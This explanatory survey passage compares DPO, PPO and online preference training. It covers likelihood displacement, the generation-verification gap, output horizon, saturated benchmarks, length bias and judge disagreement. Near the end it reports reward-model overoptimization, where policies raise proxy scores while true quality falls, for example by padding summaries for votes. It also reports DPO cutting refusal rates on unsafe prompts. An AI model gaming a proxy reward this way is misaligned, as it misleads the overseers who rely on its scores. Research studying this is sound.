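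This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a vector representing the context. Training on a pair moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their vectors have in common cancels.

In this invented example, the first number in each word's vector measures how positive the word is and the second measures how absolute it is. Suppose "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the context vector changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. The loss improves because "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

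Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and labeled refusals as preferred over compliant answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to choose between them. Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on test prompts.

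Every response in this data came from the starting model that DPO then trained, as in the film-review task. The drop did not occur when DPO used human-labeled responses from a variety of other models. Sampling pairs from the starting model therefore doesn't guarantee good results, because the two responses may not differ in the way that matters.

The film-review task would detect a catastrophic shift from positive to negative text, since the classifier scores whatever the trained policy writes. DPO's high scores suggest that any displacement there mostly favored other positive continuations. But the classifier's scores wouldn't show whether these continuations were worse in some other way.

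Displacement does occur on Reddit posts. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO after supervised fine-tuning, and both the preferred and the rejected summaries became less likely than under the reference policy. They argue that this is normal, because any change to the policy must, on average, make outputs sampled from the reference policy less likely. If developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred outputs, as the original DPO paper recommends, those outputs should therefore lose probability during DPO too.

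This shows that a fall doesn't prove failure, but it doesn't show where the probability goes. One clue is that, in the same paper, searching for more probable summaries improved the win rate at first, but considering more than five candidates at a time made the summaries much longer and worse. Some of the policy's most probable outputs were bad ones that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

Song and colleagues have another reason not to worry about every fall. If the data contains only mediocre outputs, the policy should move probability from them to better ones. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1, the reference finds them equally likely, and the pairs compare only the two worse ones. If the rewards follow a simple pattern that the policy can learn, it can work out that the unseen output is best. With β at 1, the best policy gives it a probability of 98.9%, while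 the preferred output in the data falls from 33% to 1.1%. (The paper's own version has the pairs compare the two better outputs, which doesn't produce this effect.)

In a simulation with 100 outputs and shared features, both DPO and an online method found the best output even though it was missing from the data. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen outputs regardless of their quality. Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy would have lowered it, so the optimizer or starting point probably contributed to the increase. Sharing parameters can therefore help or hurt DPO, depending on whether the similarities the model has learned match those that matter for the task.

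### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

Preference pairs in mathematics and code are often nearly identical. Two solutions might differ only in one digit. Everything before that digit has the same probability in both, so it cancels from the DPO loss. The loss therefore does nothing to keep the correct reasoning before the digit likely. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues suggested earlier in 2024 that pairs with few differing tokens cause likelihood displacement.

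Fisch and colleagues analyze the problem with a policy that has one score per word and ignores word order. If the vocabulary is "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, training on a pair in which "good film" beats "bad film" raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves that of "film" unchanged. The probability of "good film" first rises from 11% to 16%, but it falls to 4.5% once the two changing scores have each moved by 3. By then, the probability of "good good" has reached 90%. The researchers show that the probability of preferred outputs falls faster when the pairs are more similar. Stopping training early can limit the drop, but the policy may not have learned enough from the more distinct pairs.

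A sentiment classifier could well give "good good" a high score, so the film-review task might not expose this failure except through a high KL divergence. A judge of Reddit summaries would reject that output at once. Neither task often tests for the failure, because independently sampled continuations and summaries rarely differ by a single token.

The number of differing tokens is also a poor guide to which pairs cause trouble. Razin and colleagues instead propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which uses the model's own representations:

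$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the model's context vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected outputs. A higher score means the model represents the two outputs as more similar. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences. Groups with higher scores always produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict displacement.

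Small differences can even be useful. *DCRM* (2025) proposes that the best preference pairs differ greatly in quality but little in other ways, so that DPO learns fewer irrelevant differences. This is compatible with the CHES results, because changing one word can greatly change the model's representation. Which loss to use for corrections to reasoning is still an open question. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) uses supervised learning on the corrected passages and leaves a comparison with DPO to future work.

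### Corrected losses

The simplest correction adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred output likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and increased refusals. Other methods lower the probability of rejected outputs less strongly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) does this to counter a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from most outputs to the one that was already most likely.

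Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model. Their distillation loss trains the policy to match the difference between two reward scores:

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

This gives the policy a finite target. In the three-output example, a reward gap of 0.2 with β at 0.1 would make output 1 about 7.4 times as likely as output 2, instead of infinitely more likely. But with only that pair, the policy could still put a probability of 0.9 on output 3, because the loss doesn't include it. The method's guarantee requires pairs that cover all possible outputs. The reward model makes it easier to add pairs, since it can score outputs that no person has labeled.

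Their pessimistic version of DPO deals with the missing output more directly by adding a KL penalty that grows when the policy stops producing what the reference policy would write. Moving 0.9 of the probability away from outputs 1 and 2 therefore incurs a large penalty. Unlike HyPO's penalty, this one uses samples from the reference policy.

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation and pessimism on Reddit summaries. They relabeled the pairs with a reward model that stood in for human judgement, then selected training sets in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time. Their methods, especially those that combined distillation with pessimism, did significantly better than DPO and IPO on the biased data. Performance was similar on unbiased data, so an ordinary Reddit comparison would have given little reason to replace DPO's loss.

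## Why does the length of the output matter?

Film-review continuations and Reddit summaries are short as well as similar to one another. An output's horizon is the number of tokens or reasoning steps it contains before it is scored. In Hugging Face's version of the film-review task, the model writes 4 to 16 tokens. The Reddit posters' own summaries have 24 to 48 tokens, and some experiments let the model write up to 53. A programming-contest solution commonly takes a few hundred tokens, and a model that reasons at length may write thousands before it answers. Longer horizons are harder for every method, and some evidence suggests they are especially hard for offline methods.

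### One score for many steps

Suppose a model solves problems in steps, gets each step right 95% of the time regardless of the others, and earns a reward only if every step is right.

| Steps | Chance that all are right | Chance that a given step was wrong, if the output failed | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 60% | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.03% | 169 |

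With 100 steps, a failure reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If we put the chance of an error at a given step at 5% before seeing the score, a failure would raise that estimate only to 5.03%. A success is much more informative, but it is rare.

In practice, one mistake does not necessarily ruin an output. A model can correct an earlier mistake, and a summary with one clumsy phrase can still be the better of two. Tokens also differ in importance (much of a program is routine syntax), so token count is only a rough measure of horizon.

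A preference label doesn't show which tokens made one output better than the other. PPO usually receives only one score per output, which doesn't show this either. So if length hurts offline training more, there must be another reason.

### Why online and offline training should tie

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start by proving that online and offline training give the same result under idealized assumptions. They compare an ordinary reward model, which scores the output as a whole, with a policy used as a reward model, which scores the output by adding up the log-probabilities it assigns to the tokens.

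Assume that these two kinds of model can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and that training finds the best fit to the preference pairs. Both then arrive at the same scores, so the reward model's score *r* equals the log-probability under the directly trained policy, π̂. Now use reinforcement learning to train a new policy on those scores, with a bonus for randomness in place of the usual KL penalty. The best policy gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its score:

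$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}=\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning finds the same policy as direct training. The proof holds for any number of preference pairs and any coverage. With a reference policy, the same result holds for DPO, provided that the policy can represent the best solutions. The advantage that Song and colleagues proved for PPO does not hold here, because the reward model can be as wrong about unseen outputs as a policy can.

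All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original pairs. Using the model to label fresh outputs adds no new human judgements, so online training can at best make better use of the old ones.

### Online training still won

Swamy and colleagues then compared offline and online DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models. Both versions used the same loss, SFT model, human preference pairs and training settings. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They drew all the samples in one batch before training, so this was a milder form of online training than PPO.

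GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with the posters' own on 600 test posts. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, from three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
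| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same starting SFT model and the same number of training steps, online DPO led by about 6 points at both model sizes. The standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points with 600 posts, so a single run would leave some doubt about this lead. Using three seeds at each size makes chance a less likely explanation.

A weak baseline is also unlikely to explain online training's advantage. The researchers tuned offline DPO extensively and report that it scored well above earlier published results. They also measured the training objective directly, in case GPT-4o was biased toward the online model's style, and online training still did better.

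### Explanations that fell short

The experimental result contradicts the proof, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations that other researchers had suggested, including that offline DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference. But both versions used the same form of regularization, and Song and colleagues had found that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples improved DPO but did not make it as good as PPO.

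Fresh samples might also make optimization easier even if they contain no new information, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku puzzle easier. If so, more samples should help more, but the win rate barely changed when the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts used for online training.

Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, such as the Reddit comparisons. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset by sampling pairs of summaries from the SFT model and having GPT-4o pick the better one in each pair. Online DPO starting from the SFT model now did only about as well as offline DPO. This makes sense, since online DPO was training on the same kind of samples, with labels from a learned reward model instead of GPT-4o. But a round of online training still improved the offline DPO model, which the varied-data explanation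 would not predict.

The last suggestion was that reward models generalize better than policies. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied the reward defined by a DPO policy's own probabilities. This reward fit the training pairs about as well as a separate reward model did, but it was less accurate on new pairs, especially those unlike the training data. Swamy and colleagues found a difference even on data similar to the training pairs. An ordinary reward model predicted held-out labels best, followed by a policy trained without a reference and then DPO. The ranking was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many samples. But all three had started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs, so the ranking still needs an explanation.

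### Easier to judge than to write

The researchers' explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an output can be easier to learn than producing one. In their example of a maze, you can recognize a good route by checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but to produce one you need to know the right direction at every point.

If the rule for judging outputs is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively few preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to pick from all possible policies using the same pairs. Even if the two kinds of model can express the same scoring functions, as the proof assumed, they may need different amounts of data to learn them.

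Horizon comes in because a policy writes one token at a time. To choose an early token well, it has to take account of every way the output might continue. Leaving out the reference policy, the value of choosing token *y_t* after the tokens before it is

$$Q(x,y_{1:t})=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ y_{1:t}}e^{r(x,y)}$$

For the last token, the sum includes only one output, and the value equals the reward. For earlier tokens, the sum covers all possible endings. With a vocabulary of just 10 tokens, the first token of a two-token output has 10 possible endings, and the first token of a ten-token output has a billion. These values may be complicated even when the reward is a simple function of the finished text.

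Swamy and colleagues argue that summaries are easier to judge than to write, and as evidence they compared reward models of different sizes. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple, but the comparison doesn't measure how hard they are to write.

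They also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. The gap between online and offline DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, somewhat more than in the later version's main comparison. Under their explanation, the gap should close with enough data, because the pairs would then completely determine the best policy. They suspect this would take far more data than the Reddit set contains, so the experiment is consistent with their explanation but is only a weak test of it.

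### Two-word summaries

A better test uses a task where writing is no harder to learn than judging, so online training should lose its advantage. When the output is a single token, that token's value is just its reward. Swamy and colleagues tried to get close to this case by asking for two-word summaries of Reddit posts and lowering the maximum length from 53 tokens to 5.

People had never compared two-word summaries of these posts, so GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, picked the better one in each, supplied the reference summaries and judged the final results. The researchers trained the SFT model on the pairs with offline DPO, then gave it a round of online DPO using a reward model trained on the same pairs.

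The online round added about 1 percentage point at most. At full length, the same step added 9.6 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. The test used 6,000 posts, which gives a 95% margin of about 2 points on the difference between two models, so it would probably have detected a gain similar in size to those at full length.

Besides the change in length, GPT-4o replaced the human labelers and wrote the training summaries. The labels alone probably don't explain the result, because online training still improved the offline model when GPT-4o labeled full-length summaries. But the SFT model wrote those summaries, so that comparison doesn't rule out an effect from GPT-4o writing the training summaries. A two-word limit also leaves less room for one summary to be better than another, so both methods may have been near the best attainable score. Testing a series of limits, such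 as 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens, would be more convincing because it would show whether the benefit of online training grows with length.

### A harder reward at full length

The researchers also tried making the reward more complicated while keeping the summaries at their normal length. They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To predict this score for a post, a model would need to know the text of the reference, which it could then copy, so judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one.

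For each post, the experiment sampled 25 summaries from the SFT model and used ROUGE-L to choose the best and worst as a training pair. A round of online DPO did not improve on offline DPO. A second epoch of offline training raised the offline model's score slightly, so that model had not reached its limit.

Long outputs are therefore not enough to give online training an advantage, as the generation-verification explanation predicts. A simpler explanation is that the reward model may predict ROUGE-L poorly because it isn't given the reference summary, and training on inaccurate feedback won't help much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a reward that is hard to learn also tends to produce an inaccurate reward model.

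The two-word experiment shows that very short outputs can make online and offline training look equal. Ordinary Reddit summaries are long enough to reveal a difference, as both this study and Tang and colleagues' found, so their length can't explain why DPO beat PPO on the Reddit task in 2023. DPO also beat PPO on the film reviews, which are closer in length to the two-word summaries. If short outputs alone determined the result, the two should have tied there.

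### Judging without being able to write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. If DPO's implicit reward is inaccurate because the policy has to learn both to write answers and to judge them, the reward should do badly on problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route is quick, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

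Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet the policy generated no correct routes, even for the networks in its training data.

A policy can give a correct output the highest implicit reward and still almost never generate it, because the implicit reward depends on how much the output's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a correct route a probability of one in a trillion. If training doubles that and leaves the probabilities of incorrect routes unchanged, the correct route gets the highest reward, but its probability is still only two in a trillion.

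The researchers instead blame the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. Training that raises the reward of one response may not raise the reward of a paraphrase. After training on general chat preferences, implicit reward models were less accurate than separate reward models on paraphrased and translated responses. The implicit models were about as accurate or better on mathematics and code, so inaccurate rewards are not an obvious explanation for DPO's bad results on code.

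The Hamiltonian result is still consistent with Swamy and colleagues' larger claim that a reward model helps training find good policies with less data. But online training would also struggle on the Hamiltonian problem, because if the policy never writes a correct route, there are no successes to reinforce. Similarly, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would rarely get 100 steps in a row right. Online training may therefore help most on problems that are long enough to be hard but that the policy can sometimes solve.

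### Gaps that don't need length

The proof that online and offline training perform equally well also requires that both models can represent the right answer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when one or both can't. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimization. The table compares DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, as in PPO.

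| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win |

If both models have exactly the same limitations, the two methods tie again, though online DPO can sometimes beat both.

One example shows how a limited policy hurts DPO. Of three possible answers, A and B have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. The policy's score for C is always halfway between its scores for A and B. In the preference data, A and B are equally good and both beat C. DPO can't rank A above C without ranking B below it, so its best fit gives each answer, including the bad one, a third of the time. Reinforcement learning can favor A and make B unlikely. With β at 0.1, it gives one of the good answers more than 99.9% of the time.

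Each answer in this example is a single choice, so a gap can appear even when the output is as short as possible. Fresh data doesn't close the gap, because online DPO ends up with the same policy as offline DPO.

Length matters more when data is limited. Shi and colleagues study two-token outputs whose true reward depends on only *k* of *d* features. This lets a reward model learn from fewer preference pairs than DPO, whose score for the first token must also reflect what the reference policy is likely to write next, which brings in the other features. With *n* preference pairs, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to *k* log *d*/*n*, while DPO's can't shrink faster than *d*/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, *k* log *d* is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants.

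That comparison is too favorable to the reward model, because the faster rate is for a method restricted to *k* features, and finding the best *k* is generally impractical. For a practical method, the paper proves only an upper limit on error proportional to the square root of *k* log *d*/*n*. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only with at least about *d*² pairs, or a million in this example. With a million pairs, DPO's error is at least 0.001 and the practical method's is at most about 0.008, again ignoring constants. These limits therefore don't prove that a reward model trained with a practical method would beat DPO. The theorem also doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, although the researchers expect the same reasoning to apply, so it doesn't show how the gap grows with length.

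Experiments with GPT-2-large on safety preferences support the general idea. With few training pairs, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO did. Freezing half of the policy's layers favored reinforcement learning, and weakening the reward model favored DPO.

Shi and colleagues attribute PPO's defeat in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model. That may explain why ordinary PPO lost, but PPO also lost when Rafailov and colleagues gave it the classifier's true score.

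### Is length to blame on code and reasoning?

The programming experiments by Xu and colleagues differed from summarization tests in length, difficulty and reward quality all at once. Programs are much longer than summaries, contest problems are hard, and PPO received exact test results instead of learned scores. Shi and colleagues cite PPO's success there as evidence that a good reward is valuable. Swamy and colleagues' account would instead attribute that success to programs being easier to check than to write, and neither explanation requires length itself to matter.

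The two-word experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of horizon, but it tested summaries. A similar test for reasoning could use problems that take 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, chosen so that the starting model solves the same share at every length. Researchers would train one copy of the model with offline DPO and another with online DPO, and check all the answers with the same program. If the gap between the two copies widened with the number of steps, that would be good evidence that horizon matters. The comparisons on code and reasoning discussed so far did not control length this way.

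Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, such as extended conversations and the work of AI agents, but they did not test this. Some developers use offline DPO for such tasks anyway. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it to train agents for multi-step research, avoiding the high cost of online training. A fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task, and a language model scored them. The developers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs. Each label covers an entire attempt, so it provides very little information about individual steps. Even if the resulting agent works well, testing the prediction would require comparing it with the same agent trained online, on the same tasks and with the same evaluator.

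## What happens when the reward is easy to maximize?

Besides having short outputs, the film-review task is easy because the classifier rewards positive text, and a model fine-tuned on film reviews already writes plenty of it. A test is saturated when most competent methods score near the maximum, so that it no longer separates them. The film-review task can saturate after a policy has moved only slightly from its starting point. Reddit summaries have no obvious ceiling on quality, but the comparison summaries are weak, judges often disagree, and a policy can gain votes by writing longer summaries.

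### A pass-fail example

Suppose every output either succeeds or fails, and the reference policy succeeds with probability *p*. To raise the success rate to *q* with as little KL divergence as possible, a policy should multiply the probability of every success by one factor and that of every failure by another. The KL divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\min}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

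The best policy under the usual objective has this form because it multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. If the policy succeeds on every try, *q* is 1 and the formula reduces to −ln *p*.

The table compares a task where the reference policy succeeds half the time with one where it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The third and fourth rows use the data amounts from the original DPO experiment, where Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on 150,000 pairs and PPO with 1,024 samples per step.

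| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Least KL divergence for success on every try | 0.69 nats | 6.9 nats |
| Least KL divergence for a 95% success rate | 0.49 nats | 6.36 nats |
| Pairs with one success and one failure, out of 150,000 | about 75,000 | about 300 |
| Chance that 1,024 samples contain no success | practically zero | 36% |
| Samples that best-of-N needs for a 95% success rate | 5 | about 3,000 |

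On the easier task, both methods train on many successes and only have to make them about twice as likely. On the harder one, few of DPO's pairs include a success, and many of PPO's early batches contain none. Competitive programming is closer to the harder task. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on CodeContests, the SFT model solved 0.9% of problems within ten attempts, so its average success rate per attempt was between 0.09% and 0.9%.

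The example is idealized because the IMDb classifier gives graded scores, so a policy that already writes only positive reviews can still raise its average from 0.90 to 0.99. A similar calculation works for graded scores, though. If a policy writes only what the classifier ranks in the top 5% of the reference policy's continuations, its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats. Rafailov and colleagues set KL targets for PPO ranging from 3 to 12 nats. If about half of the reference policy's reviews are positive, the top 5% probably score close to the maximum. Even the PPO runs with the lowest target could therefore have scored very well, and any shortfall came from using the allowed divergence inefficiently.

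Amini and colleagues tested ODPO, their variant of DPO, on film reviews and found that the last gains in positive sentiment can come with a large increase in KL divergence. With 10,000 training pairs, the average probability of positive sentiment came close to its maximum of 1, but the KL divergence was about ten times as large as with 7,500 pairs. They also compared ways of calculating the offset that ODPO adds to DPO's loss. Two versions both reached rewards of around 0.8 but differed in KL divergence, which was 0.4 for one and about 1 for the other.

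### What the frontier leaves out

A reward-KL frontier shows how efficiently a method reaches a known reward. But the most efficient method may not be the one that can achieve the best result.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares PPO with best-of-N sampling. Best-of-N improved its outputs with far less KL divergence, but PPO eventually reached a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially and add little KL divergence.

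The film-review frontier is also weak evidence of how well a method finds rare good outputs, because good outputs are common from the start. It doesn't test learning from people either, since the classifier labels every pair without error. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 error-free comparisons barely beat chance. DPO had 75 times as many pairs in the film-review experiment, so that experiment could not show how well either method works when labels are scarce or inconsistent.

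The frontier also doesn't measure fluency or variety, except to the extent that losing them increases the KL divergence. Suppose a policy always responds to a prompt with the same ten-token continuation, and the reference policy gives each of those tokens a probability of 30%. The KL divergence is 12 nats, which is within the range of PPO's targets. If the continuation is very positive, the policy gets an excellent score, and it is at the same point on the frontier as a policy that writes many different reviews with the same average score and KL divergence.

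The evidence that high sentiment scores can accompany poor text is mostly indirect. Rafailov and colleagues chose GPT-2-large and a larger classifier because the default models produced low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards. Unlikelihood training had a usable frontier on film reviews but filled Reddit summaries with a single repeated word. In earlier sentiment experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers strongly preferred a policy trained on human choices to one trained on a classifier. These results show why a reader would want a measure of repetition and some human ratings next to the frontier, though they don't show that DPO or PPO wrote degenerate film reviews.

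### Weak reference summaries

On the Reddit task, methods usually have to beat the posters' own summaries, which are often mediocre because the posters didn't write them for a summarization test. When labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7, Stiennon and colleagues found that 23% of the posters' summaries received a 7, compared with 45% of those from their 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model. For the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model of the same size, the figure was 20%, so supervised training alone nearly matched the posters.

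| Policy | Parameters | Judge | Win rate over the posters' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 billion | People | 61% |
| PPO, Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | People | about 70% |
| PPO, Rafailov and colleagues | 6 billion | GPT-4 | 57% |
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | 6 billion | GPT-4 | about 61% |
| PPO, Huang and colleagues | 6.9 billion | GPT-3.5 | nearly 80% |
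| Online DPO, Swamy and colleagues | 2.8 billion | GPT-4o | 61% |

The highest win rate in later work is well above those in the DPO paper, though the increase has not been steady, and the judges and model sizes differ. The task has not saturated at these levels, but comparing methods against a fixed opponent they can beat becomes less useful as they improve. Suppose people prefer method A to method B 55% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. If B beats the posters' summaries half the time, A beats them 55% of the time, and about 760 posts are enough to detect the difference. If B wins 90% of the time, A wins only 91.7%, and detecting the same difference in quality takes about 2,300 posts. If B wins 98% of the time, it takes more than 10,000.

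Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the two methods' summaries directly, as Rafailov and colleagues did in their human study. Direct comparison does not solve the problems of length and disagreement.

### How length buys votes

A longer summary can cover more of the post, so a policy may win votes simply by writing more. Although Stiennon and colleagues filtered the posts by summary length, their models learned to write longer summaries. After they controlled for length, preference for their PPO models over the posters' summaries fell by about 5 percentage points, but the largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of the gap between that model and the SFT model of the same size.

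Part of the problem was that the reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. The researchers asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. Overall, people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the largest reward model tested scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, those figures fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. Training a policy on this reward can therefore encourage it to add words even when cutting them would help.

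Huang and colleagues found that reward whitening, a PPO setting, seems to affect the win rate mainly through summary length. Whitening divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation to keep their scale stable. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often than those trained without it, but the two did about equally well when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. A team that looked only at the overall win rate would have concluded that whitening makes summaries worse.

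Some longer summaries are better, and the task doesn't specify the right trade-off between coverage and brevity. But if two algorithms produce summaries of different lengths, their win rates partly reflect the difference in length.

### What disagreement hides

When two volunteers in the DPO paper's human study judged the same pair of DPO and PPO summaries, they agreed 65% of the time. A simple model shows how much this could blur the result. Assume that one summary in each pair is truly better, and that each person independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong:

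$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.65$$

This gives an error rate of about 23%. If DPO's summary is truly better in a share *t* of the pairs, the share of votes for DPO is

$$e+(1-2e)\,t\approx 0.23+0.55\,t$$

The observed 58% of votes for DPO would then correspond to a true share of about 65%. Errors pull every result toward 50%, leaving just over half of the real margin, so detecting it takes about 3.3 times as many judgements.

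The effect is smaller when one method is clearly worse. For the PPO summaries sampled at temperature 1, people agreed 87% of the time. At that rate of agreement, the same model gives an error rate of 7%, which leaves 86% of the margin.

The correction depends on treating disagreement as error. If two people disagree because one values brevity and the other wants every detail, there is no underlying 65% to recover. An LLM judge can reduce random variation, but it may also consistently favor certain kinds of answers, and changing GPT-4's prompt reversed the order of DPO and PPO.

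### Pushing a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues found overoptimization on Reddit summaries when they trained PPO policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model. Labelers preferred the lightly optimized policies' summaries to the original model's. With more optimization, predicted scores kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

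Gao and colleagues measured this overoptimization using general instructions instead of Reddit posts. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for people and labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against the proxies. Since the gold model could score any output, they could see when raising the proxy score stopped improving the outputs.

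They found that simple formulas described the gold score. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the formulas and depend on the proxy. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 for PPO, the gold score rises from zero to a peak of 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, then falls to 0.98 at 25 nats and to zero at about 55. For any positive constants, the formulas imply that all the improvement is gone when the KL divergence reaches a fixed multiple of its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 for PPO and four for best-of-N.

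The best-of-N formula was chosen using samples of up to 1,000 outputs (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 outputs (about 10 nats). The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent error of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, about half of any measured gain is real, so the true reward still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

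Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. A larger policy didn't make it worse. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. A frontier drawn with the proxy would therefore have shown an improvement that was absent from the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

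The film-review frontier avoids this error because the classifier's score falls if ordinary PPO exploits a flaw in its learned reward model. For DPO, or for PPO trained directly on the classifier, there is no separate measure of quality that could fall while the reward rises.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but training can still run too long or move the model too far from its starting point. The original DPO paper left this as an open question after its dialogue win rate fell slightly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the question on Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They compared DPO with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, and SLiC, whose loss stops pushing them apart once the gap is large enough. They trained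 Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those written by the posters.

With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with looser KL constraints typically did best after training on only 25% of the data, and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods, and at the largest size it showed little or none.

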